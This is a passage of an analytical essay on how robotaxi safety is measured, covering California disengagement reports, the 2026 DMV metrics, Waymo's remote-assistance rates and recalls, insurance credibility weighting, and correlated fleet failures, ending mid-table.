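Federal crash reports don't include mileage, but from 2014 until 2026 California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars had driven themselves and how often they had disengaged, meaning switched back to manual driving. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so even a small test fleet usually had enough to calculate a rate.

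Companies had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, they gave the date, the type of road, a description of the cause, and who or what had initiated the disengagement. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, called the two companies "the leaders in the clubhouse" for 2020.

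Claims Journal (2020) reported that companies questioned the value of the data, although the public had no other standardised measure of the technology. The privacy director of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, however, called the reports "the only way the public can find out what's happening" in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*. The group's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* used the 2025 figures to argue that Nuro, which supplies Uber's planned robotaxis, was not ready.

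| Reporting year | Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (Consumer Watchdog) | Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2016 (Consumer Watchdog) | Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |
| 2020 (Crowe) | Waymo | – | – | 29,945 |
| 2020 (Crowe) | Cruise | – | – | 28,520 |
| 2025 (Consumer Watchdog) | Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| 2025 (Consumer Watchdog) | Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
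| 2025 (Consumer Watchdog) | Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Taken literally, these figures mean that Waymo's cars needed a human driver more often in 2025 than in 2020, although the company had opened a large driverless service in the state between those years. They also put Cruise almost level with Waymo less than three years before the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service.

### Why miles per disengagement misleads

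Companies decided for themselves which takeovers to count. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, notes that each company had its own definition of a disengagement. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and left out the takeovers where nothing bad would have followed. This is arguably better than counting every takeover, because it picks out the ones that mattered. But outsiders could not check the simulations, and a company that reported every takeover looked worse for doing so.

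Test drivers also differ in how cautious they are. People, rather than the software, initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, and many of them were following instructions to take over if they had any doubt. This caution makes testing safer but worsens the ratio. A company could therefore have improved its ratio by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which regulators should not want.

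Testing on easy roads also improves the ratio. Ordinary streets accounted for about 60% of disengagements in 2022 but 24% in 2023, so the mix of testing had probably changed a good deal. Companies reported their mileage by vehicle and month but not by type of road, so the ratio could not be adjusted for road type.

The requirement also applied only to cars with testing permits. A company's commercial driverless service ran under a deployment permit, so it was not included in the reports. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles for all of 2025, while Hubbard's figures imply that its cars drove about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter alone. A company that tests mainly new software, new vehicles and unfamiliar places will have more disengagements than one still testing on roads it knows well. As a programme matures, its easiest driving moves into the commercial service, so its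 ratio may get worse. This could explain why Waymo's ratio declined after 2020, though the totals alone cannot confirm it.

In an invented example, two programmes each drive 100,000 miles on similar roads. Programme A tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt and reports every takeover. Programme B tells its drivers to wait and reports only the takeovers that prevented a crash, according to its simulations. Programme A is safer, but its reported disengagement rate is ten times worse.

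| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 4 | 10 |
| Takeovers out of caution | 96 | 30 |
| Disengagements reported | 100 | 10 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per prevented crash | 25,000 | 10,000 |

Without a driver, B's car would crash two and a half times as often as A's. If B had also chosen easier roads, the real difference would be even larger and the published ratios more misleading.

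Zoox's lead over Waymo in 2025 could have arisen in a similar way, or Zoox's test cars may really have needed less help. The ratio is not enough to tell which. When the California DMV released the final set of reports, it warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Very large differences in the ratio probably still reflected real differences between the systems. In 2016, Waymo's ratio was about 7,500 times Bosch's, and differing definitions and cautious drivers seem unlikely to explain all of that gap. A company whose drivers take over more than once a mile is clearly not close to removing them. But the ratio was least reliable for comparing the leading companies, which was its most common use.

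### What the stated causes revealed

Companies also had to describe what caused each disengagement, and researchers learned more from these descriptions than from the ratio. Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by the part of the driving task that went wrong. Errors in predicting what other road users would do were the most common, at 24%, followed by errors in planning the car's own path, at 21%, and in perceiving the surroundings, at 17%. Hardware, software and other system problems made up another 17%.

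These percentages mostly reflect Apple rather than the industry as a whole, because Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The shares that Khan and colleagues give for each company imply that Apple filed about 3,400 of the 3,514 reports that listed prediction as the cause. At Waymo, about half of the disengagements concerned control of the car, such as keeping in lane or braking.

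Companies also described disengagements in little detail. The 8,216 reports for 2022 contained only 238 different descriptions, so companies were mostly reusing stock phrases. In an earlier analysis summarised by Khan and colleagues, researchers had to discard about 147,000 of nearly 160,000 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 because two companies had described every human intervention only as "operator takeover".

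Another study in their review looked at more than 2,500 reports from 2021 and separated faults from what engineers call functional insufficiencies. A fault is a breakdown in something such as a sensor or a program. An insufficiency occurs when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, so the car misses an object or wrongly predicts which way a cyclist will turn. Insufficiencies caused 69% of the disengagements and faults only 14%. A regulator that asked only about faults would therefore miss the causes of most disengagements.

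### The 2026 rules

California first planned to collect more disengagement data. A draft of its new rules would have made the reports monthly and extended them to commercial services. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed both changes. A later draft would also have counted every takeover that a test driver thought appropriate, which would have removed much of the companies' discretion over what to count.

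The industry objected that many disengagements happen for routine reasons and have little to do with safety. The California DMV agreed, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it ended the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". This is a fair criticism of the ratio, but less fair of the descriptions, which better forms could have improved.

The rules the department adopted on April 28, 2026 also set mileage thresholds for permits and give it new enforcement powers. Companies now report four other measures monthly instead of disengagements. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, in late August at the earliest.

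| Measure | What a company reports | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployed cars that rely on a human to take over |
| Vehicle immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and commercial service |
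| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph), braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | All miles in autonomous mode on public roads | Testing and commercial service |

The full name of the first measure is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing a destination. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines a failure as a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that work "on a sustained basis". Companies must report these failures whatever their simulations predict, so they can no longer leave out takeovers for the reason Waymo used to give.

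Companies can still disagree about what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a test car fails to notice a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and the driver brakes just in time. If every sensor and program ran as designed, the company could reasonably conclude that nothing had malfunctioned. Another company might report the same event, because the definition also covers "degraded" performance. On the narrower reading, most takeovers like those in the 2021 study would go unreported, even if the cars had not improved. The old reports included many of them, mixed in with takeovers that were merely precautionary.

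California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* narrows the measure further by covering only two types of permit, one for testing with a driver and one for deployed "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. A commercial robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its failures appear only if they lead to another event the company must report, such as an immobilisation or a crash.

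Immobilisations are the most useful addition for judging services that already carry the public. The California State Assembly paper says the department previously knew of them only from social media and the news. Companies must now report the time, place and duration of each one, and say whether the car was on railway tracks, in the way of an emergency vehicle or stuck close to others from the same fleet. Unlike a count of disengagements, these details distinguish a two-minute stop that is only a nuisance from one that blocks a fire station.

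The definition leaves out many stops that other road users would notice. If a car blocked a junction for ten minutes while waiting for advice from a remote worker, then drove away by itself, its operator would not have to report an immobilisation. The Assembly paper gives as an example of the problem the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when traffic lights failed and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. But it adds that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not count under the new rule.

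An operator could lower its count of reported stoppages by having remote staff guide stuck cars out of the lane. This would usually benefit everyone, but it would be a problem if staff rushed a car that could not interpret its surroundings through traffic to avoid a report. The count can also rise through no fault of the operator, as in 2023, when activists disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

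Hard braking matters because other drivers may run into a car that stops without good reason. The Assembly paper cites research finding that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators also examined Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. The new reports include the type of object that triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as one option. A cluster of reports with that entry would suggest that a car was braking for things that were not there.

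However, a raw count of hard braking is ambiguous. Braking hard for a child is the right response, and a car that never brakes hard may be driving smoothly or failing to detect hazards. The department narrowed the measure for this reason, after companies warned that it would include harmless manoeuvres. It also dropped a requirement to explain what had contributed to each event, although those explanations would have helped to separate good braking from bad.

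The speed threshold excludes a lot of city driving, since the default limit in Californian residential districts is 25 mph. The deceleration threshold might lead engineers to soften borderline braking slightly to stay under it. A company could cheat more crudely by stopping its test cars from ever braking harder than 5 m/s², but from 35 mph they would then need about 24 metres to stop, compared with 15 metres at 8 m/s². This is unlikely, because the resulting crashes would presumably be worse for the company than the reports it avoided.

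Mileage is the denominator for all the other measures and for the crash reports that companies must also file. Under the rule, companies must report miles by vehicle and type of permit but, as in the old reports, not by type of road. Analysts will therefore be able to map where cars got stuck, but they won't know how many miles the cars drove there.

Companies compile all four of these reports themselves. The rules also let police officers issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated car break a traffic law, which gives the department some evidence from outside the companies. A company cannot lower the number of notices by redefining what counts, but the number will depend on where officers patrol and how readily they write notices, so it will not be a reliable rate either.

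### How often robotaxis need remote help

A disengagement recorded help from someone in the driver's seat, but driverless services get help from people in an office. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice while the software drives. Remote assistance is a commercial service's closest equivalent to a disengagement, and it is relevant to Cummings's question of how much a robotaxi's safety record depends on people.

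Waymo's cars had 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. In 2025, test drivers disengaged Waymo's cars once every 19,234 miles. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that the cars need people 90 times as often without a test driver aboard. Most of the remote requests may be simple software queries that a test driver would never have noticed.

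The rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from spring to summer, so the cars showed no sign of becoming more independent over this short period. But the cars were also returning to freeways and the service area was growing, and this harder driving could have hidden an improvement in the software.

A car that stops and requests help when it is uncertain may be safer than one that proceeds without help, so a high rate of requests does not necessarily indicate danger. An operator could halve its rate by raising the level of uncertainty at which its cars request help. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo also distinguished between a car that receives help during a stop and one that needs help to proceed. To judge whether a falling rate reflected safer driving, one would need to know what the cars had requested help with and what happened when they stopped requesting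 it.

The quarterly average also does not show what happens when many cars need help at once. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo had programmed its cars to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights. During the San Francisco power cut on December 20, 2025, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars caused delays and congestion.

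In summer 2026, Waymo's staff in California handled an average of 73 stops an hour. As a rough estimate, 500 cars that each reached a dark traffic light every ten minutes would generate 3,000 requests an hour, about 40 times as many. An operator with enough staff for ordinary days, and some to spare, would fall far behind. The quarter's average rate would barely change, because a few bad hours make little difference over 33 million miles of driving.

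The commission, or CPUC, has a broader category for such incidents than the DMV does. It defines a stoppage event as one in which automated vehicles "have stopped and are not moving when they should be", however they start moving again. That would include cars waiting in a queue for remote help. Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage data from the power cut were confidential, then released them voluntarily while reserving the right to keep its regular quarterly figures private.

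San Francisco told the commission that, even with Waymo's data, its own records could not show the full effect of the stopped cars on emergency services. It did identify three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response.

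## Whether a past record holds for new software, new roads and a larger fleet

Crash rates, disengagements and requests for remote help describe past driving, but passengers, insurers and regulators mostly need to know about future driving. The difference hardly matters for human drivers, because a city's drivers change little from year to year. But a robotaxi operator can replace the software in every car within two weeks and start service in a new city within months. Waymo's driverless fleet also grew by almost half in a year, from 3,067 vehicles in November 2025 to 4,488.

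### Pooling miles from different releases

Waymo calculates its published crash rates from all its driverless miles to date, across all software releases. It argues that recent driving dominates the total because its mileage has grown so fast, and that splitting the miles by release would leave less data for each. It also argues that car safety researchers routinely pool data. The IIHS, for example, has measured the benefit of features such as automatic emergency braking by combining data on several manufacturers' systems. Waymo adds that its crash comparison measures its overall effect on road safety, while its safety framework covers each new release.

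Recent driving does make up most of the record, since more than half of Waymo's 271.3 million miles are newer than the results it had published by January 2026. The comparison with emergency braking is less convincing, because an average across manufacturers suits a regulator deciding whether to require a technology in every car, while a robotaxi passenger is riding with one particular software release.

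Reimer's objection that the cars keep changing matters less if a single release gets a lot of driving. In late November, Waymo's cars were driving 6 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 23 injury crashes at the benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars would have about four at their usual rate. That gap is wide enough that one ordinary week could show a release to be safer than human drivers. If a release doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, its cars would have about 32 such crashes in four weeks instead of 16, so the change would probably be visible within a month.

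Waymo therefore now has enough data to publish injury crash rates by release, or at least by month. It still has good reason to pool data across releases when measuring deaths or small changes. An 80% chance of detecting a release with 20% more injury crashes would require about 250 million miles, or more than nine months at the November pace, and Waymo would presumably have replaced the software by then. If Waymo restarted its mileage count after major updates, as Koopman proposes, it would lose little of its evidence on injuries but nearly all of its evidence on deaths.

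### The school-bus fault

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes its school-bus fault to a flawed update, as Cummings suspected. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

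The feature for keeping clear of buses had not caused this behaviour in earlier software. It became dangerous when engineers changed a different part of the program. A long record with the earlier release was no evidence about how the feature would work with that change, because no car had driven with both.

Waymo put the August release into wide use in mid-September, after nearly four weeks. The first known incident came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault. None of the incidents involved a collision, so the release could have had a perfect crash record throughout.

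It is less clear how far the problem persisted after the correction. The last of the 12 citations dates from November 14, when some cars may still have been waiting for the new software. But Mawakana admitted in February that the software was not a total fix, which suggests the problem had not gone away entirely. Waymo's mention of a rise in October also implies that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before. The correction probably removed only one of several causes of the behaviour.

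### How insurers weigh a short record

An insurer that covers robotaxis in a new city has to set a price before the cars have any record there. It can look at the operator's crashes elsewhere, but the new city may be more or less dangerous. Once the cars have driven there for a while, the insurer also has a local record, which is relevant but short. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, combine the two with a method called credibility theory. In the version that Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published in 1970, the estimate for a city is

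Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate for all cities), where Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the exposure in that city, such as millions of miles driven. K is the variance of results within a city, adjusted for exposure, divided by the variance between the cities' underlying rates. K is larger when each city's results vary more from one period to the next, and smaller when the underlying rates differ more between cities. K is also measured in miles, and a city with K miles of driving has a Z of one half, so its own record and the general average count equally.

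Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The cars drove an estimated 116 million miles over that period. Waymo reported these crashes to NHTSA regardless of who was at fault. They are roughly ten times as common as insurance claims against the company.

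| City | Crashes | Estimated miles | Own rate per million miles | Weight Z | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. For Austin, Z is 7.3/(7.3 + 56), or about 0.12, so the city's own rate of 10.15 gets 12% of the weight and the four-city average of 5.59 gets the other 88%. The resulting estimate for Austin is about 6.1, only slightly above the average.

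A new city has no miles and a Z of zero, so its estimate is the average from elsewhere. The local record's weight would be less than 2% after a million miles and would reach one half at 56 million, a cumulative total that Waymo has passed only in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. On these figures, an operator could run a sizeable service in a new city for years before the local record carried more weight in an insurer's estimate than the record from other places.

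The weights are surprisingly low for cities with so many crashes. If crash counts varied only by chance, following a Poisson distribution, K would be less than a million miles and Austin's weight would be about 0.9. The published weights imply that crash rates within a city varied about 25 times as much as chance would explain. Poor mileage estimates are a more likely explanation than real changes in danger between quarters and software versions, since Waymo doesn't publish its miles by version.

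The results show signs of this. About 99% of the crashes carry the same version label, and Jang's fuller model implies that this version crashes around 15 times as often per mile as the other two. That is hardly believable, and could easily happen if the estimates assigned the rarer versions miles they never drove. Jang also divided the miles among cities by each city's share of Waymo's total at the end of 2025, which gives too few miles to a city where Waymo's service has grown recently. Austin gets 7.3 million miles for all 11 months, although Waymo's totals imply that its cars drove about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone. Austin's true crash rate was probably much closer to the average than 10.15.

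Waymo's data on injury crashes suggest that its record carries over fairly well between cities. In the five areas where it publishes rates, they range from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. If the underlying rate were the same everywhere, chance would produce differences at least this large almost one time in five. Z, the weight given to a city's own record, is also low when cities are truly alike, because the average is then the best guide to each of them. A low Z is therefore a concern for a new city only if it results from noisy records. However, all five areas are established markets, and the comparison covers only their surface streets.

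Jang also tried to improve on the plain average by giving more weight to cities that resemble the new one. A machine-learning model compared cities by their road networks, land use, pedestrian and cyclist numbers, and past crashes. Boston came out as most similar to San Francisco, and Denver to Austin. The forecasts were still very uncertain. The 95% range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The middle of each range is near one crash per million miles, but this can't be compared with the rates in the table because the forecasts leave out the effect of the software version.

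To test the approach, Jang predicted each of the four cities from data on the other three. Assuming a single rate for every city gave far worse predictions than allowing the rates to differ. But using the measure of resemblance gave no better predictions than treating the cities as unrelated, and Jang estimates that reliably detecting any advantage would take about 12 cities.

Denver has the narrowest forecast, even though Jang's model allows for rain and fog but not snow. The model relies most on Austin and Phoenix for its Denver estimate. Waymo says the cities in its crash data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor its human benchmark covers driving in snow. Jang acknowledges that a measure built on human crashes may also miss dangers specific to automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo had trouble with both on freeways.

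### The freeway case

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Sataua notes that it had already been driving autonomously on freeways for years.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into lanes under construction, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

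According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

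Every driverless car had the new software by June 29. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, and those trips apparently included passengers from late July.

The fault came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo changed its software on November 6, but three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9.

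In April, California's DMV gained the power to restrict a company on one type of road. On November 11 it issued an "imminent hazard" order against Waymo's freeway driving. A spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the new incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and continued testing there with specialists at the wheel. Later in November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no permanent repair, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

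Waymo excludes freeways from its crash comparison because it considers its mileage there too limited, but including them would not have revealed the fault. The 11 incidents from October 1 to November 9 caused no collisions or injuries, so counting those drives would have added miles but no crashes.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 23% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of 11 entries without a collision would be more than one in 20. Several of the cars entered the same closure on the same day, so there were fewer than 11 independent tests.

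The effect of the June repair is hard to measure. Waymo's cars made at least 13 wrong entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and had eight incidents in the 37 days from October 1 to November 6. The fleet was larger by autumn, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen considerably. But Waymo doesn't publish its freeway miles, and its passengers had been off the freeways for two months and returned only gradually. Even if the repair made the fault less frequent, it may still be too frequent to accept near people working on foot.

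The incidents may have had different causes. The cars in Phoenix missed signs at the top of a ramp, those in the Bay Area drove between cones, and the one on Highway 280 met a moving line of police cars. A human driver would take all of these to mean that the road ahead is closed or restricted, but for the software they may be separate problems, each needing its own repair. If so, success with one is limited evidence about the others, and outsiders cannot easily estimate how many problems remain.

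The ban covers only freeways and doesn't undermine Waymo's low injury rate on city streets. But city streets have some of the same difficulties. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a second November recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. Waymo's cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, though Rivers says the company had already corrected the fault when it filed the recall.

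### Failures that the whole fleet shares

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so if one car misreads a situation, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. About three quarters of the known entries into closed freeway lanes happened on four days, in groups of five, seven, three and three.

New vehicles can inherit a weakness from older ones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems could each detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping. In an older example from the California State Assembly paper, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider in 2021 after its software treated a tiny rounding difference as a location error and shut down. The recall covered only three vehicles, but in a fleet of thousands, a bug like that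 could appear on many streets at once.

An average failure rate per mile does not show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 is stuck for one hour in every 1,000. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is stuck at any given time, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in 10 million. If they all get stuck together, the whole fleet stops for an hour about every six weeks. The average is the same in both cases, but 1,000 cars stopped at once could close a city centre, whereas a fire engine can usually get past a single stopped car.

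The problem grows with the fleet. If N cars each have a probability p of failing on a given day, the average number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are related. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars. It is zero if the cars fail independently and one if they always fail together. With a correlation of only 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 2 for a fleet of 100 cars and about 46 for a fleet of 4,488. A link too weak to notice in a small trial can therefore dominate the worst days of a large service. The correlation has no effect on the average, so an operator could report the same rate of failures per mile at every stage of its growth.

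The clearest example from Waymo is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when its cars sent more requests for help than its staff could handle. Each car was doing what its designers intended, and a few cars doing so would have caused little trouble. The harm came from many cars needing the same staff at once.

People can also deliberately crowd a street with cars. Sataua links to an August 2026 Fortune story about a San Francisco prankster who got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street. A central system sends cars wherever customers request them, so anyone who can arrange enough requests can fill a street, even if the driving software has no faults and some of the cars have perfect driving records.

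When several Apollo Go cars broke down in Wuhan in March 2026, the service stopped taking commercial orders across the city. An operator has good reason to do this when its cars share software and control systems, because the cars still running may have the same fault. A taxi company that had several unrelated breakdowns in one evening would not have this reason to take its other drivers off the road.

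Miles are also the wrong unit of exposure for such events. Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles before December 2025, but the relevant exposure was the number of large power cuts they had been through and how many cars were involved. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 30 large power cuts without a stranding to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in ten would strand the fleet. No city will have that many within the lifetime of a software release, so operators have to rely on simulation, drills and limits on how many cars can stop in one area.

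Years of trouble-free operation with 50 cars are no evidence about whether 5,000 would block a city centre, because 50 cars cannot block one however badly they perform. Reducing the size of a fleet can also be part of the remedy. When Cruise's cars were freezing at intersections and blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV got the company to halve its fleet. This reduced the number of cars that could stop together, though it would not have made any single car less likely to stop.

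### Finding faults sooner and repairing every car

Defenders of rapid growth point out that shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo installed its school-bus correction on 3,067 vehicles in 12 days and its freeway software on 3,871 vehicles in 13 days. A carmaker that recalls privately owned cars for a mechanical repair has to wait for the owners to bring them in, and some never do.

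The gain in speed can be very large. In the table below, a fault occurs once every 10 million miles on average, and the company needs eight weeks from the first incident to repair every car, the time the school-bus correction took. Each car drives as far as Waymo's cars did in late November.

| | Fleet of 100 cars | Fleet of 4,488 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per week | 134,000 | 6 million |
| Average wait for the first incident | About 75 weeks | About 12 days |
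| Further incidents during the eight-week repair | 0.1 | 4.8 |

A company with the large fleet finds the fault more than a year sooner, but its cars also have about five more incidents before the repair is complete. The earlier repair makes all later driving safer, which justifies the extra incidents if they are scraped bumpers but not if they are deaths. A company can avoid most of the extra incidents by withdrawing its cars from the situation as soon as it sees the first incident, as Waymo did when it left the freeways after the incidents of May 18. Waymo was slower to prevent incidents with school buses, and its cars were still receiving citations on November 14, more than seven weeks after the first incident.

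Updating every car quickly also does not guarantee that the fault is fixed. In the freeway case, every driverless car had the June software within two weeks, but cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. The speed of the update mattered less than whether the engineers had understood the problem. In Quartz (2026), Waymo described the June changes as addressing "an area of improvement", which does not suggest that it expected a second, larger recall within five months.

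Updates can spread faults as efficiently as repairs, as happened when Waymo's August 2025 release brought the school-bus fault to the fleet and a later update corrected it. Waymo releases software gradually, which should limit the damage, but its first known school-bus incident came about a week after the release went into wide use. The earlier, narrower use had produced either no incidents or none that Waymo noticed. Keeping part of the fleet on the previous release for longer would help engineers compare the two releases and would leave some cars unaffected if the new one failed.

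Gradual release offers much less protection against failures that depend on fleet size. The staff could answer every request from a hundred cars with new software during a power cut, but requests from thousands of cars with the same software could overwhelm them. Waymo has since updated its cars to handle dark traffic lights better, according to the California State Assembly paper. The update should reduce requests, but nobody will know how well it works across a fleet of this size until the next large power cut.

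## Whether an unsafe operator can grow as fast as a safe one

A long driving record is a poor guide to how new software will behave on unfamiliar roads. The operator's size could still be evidence of safety if dangerous companies seldom grew that large. That depends mostly on whether regulators, insurers, courts and investors stop them.

### What a ride count does to the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a ride count should change someone's mind:

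odds of safety afterwards = odds beforehand × P(volume given safe) / P(volume given unsafe)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. "Safe" can mean meeting any standard an observer cares about, such as having fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For an observer who starts at 50%, a ratio of r leads to a probability of r/(1 + r). The table applies this formula to three invented cases.

| Safe operators that reach the volume | Unsafe operators that reach it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety if the operator reaches it | Belief in safety if it falls short |
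|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 40% | 60% |

In the last row, careless operators grow faster than careful ones, so a high ride count is weak evidence of carelessness. This could happen if careful companies spent years testing while careless ones bought cars and expanded into new cities. The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial confidence. With a ratio of two, someone who began 20% confident that an operator was careful would end at 33%.

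Reaching a high volume is not evidence of safety if it is equally hard for safe and unsafe operators. The California State Assembly paper says that 36 companies hold California permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits to deploy without one. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often safe companies get through the process than unsafe ones, not on how few get through. If 6% of safe companies and 3% of unsafe ones got through, a safe company would be twice as likely to succeed as an unsafe one, the same as if the rates were 60% and 30%. Many companies may also have given up because they ran out of money, which reveals little about their cars. Cruise, one of the three that received deployment permits, later lost its permits.

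The total distance an operator has driven while staying in business is usually better evidence of its safety than its daily volume. Suppose a dangerous operator has a disaster every 5 million miles on average, and a safe one every 100 million. The chance of driving n million miles without a disaster is then e^(−n/5) for the dangerous operator and e^(−n/100) for the safe one. An operator's survival is stronger evidence of safety when disasters are more likely to close the company.

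| Miles driven by an operator still in business | Belief in safety if every disaster closes the company | Belief in safety if one disaster in five does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 55% | 51% |
| 10 million | 87% | 59% |
| 20 million | 98% | 68% |

Two operators could each drive 400,000 miles a day, enough for roughly 50,000 rides, after growing at very different rates. If an operator's service had doubled every month, it would have driven about 18 million miles in total. If it had doubled every year, the total would be about 210 million. The slower-growing operator would have had twelve times as much driving in which a disaster could have closed it.

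### Whether volume adds anything to a known crash rate

Researchers already have a good estimate of Waymo's injury crash rate. If Waymo's growth depended only on money and demand, they could learn nothing more about its safety from its ride count. They can learn more from the count only if Waymo knows more about its cars than outsiders do and uses that knowledge to decide how fast to grow.

Operators know more than outsiders because they have records of near misses, simulation results and faults that engineers found before a release. An operator that expands after seeing this private evidence is risking its own money, so an outsider might reasonably infer that the evidence was good. Economists call such an action a costly signal. In the standard example, which Michael Spence published in 1973, employers can learn something from a job applicant's education if less able people find it harder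 to get, even when the education itself teaches nothing useful.

Expansion can signal safety only if it is worthwhile for a safe operator but not for a dangerous one. Suppose an expansion would earn $20 million and each serious crash does $5 million of harm. A safe operator expects the expansion to lead to one such crash, and a dangerous operator expects ten.

| Circumstances | Safe operator's gain and expected cost | Dangerous operator's gain and expected cost | Who expands |
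|---|---|---|---|
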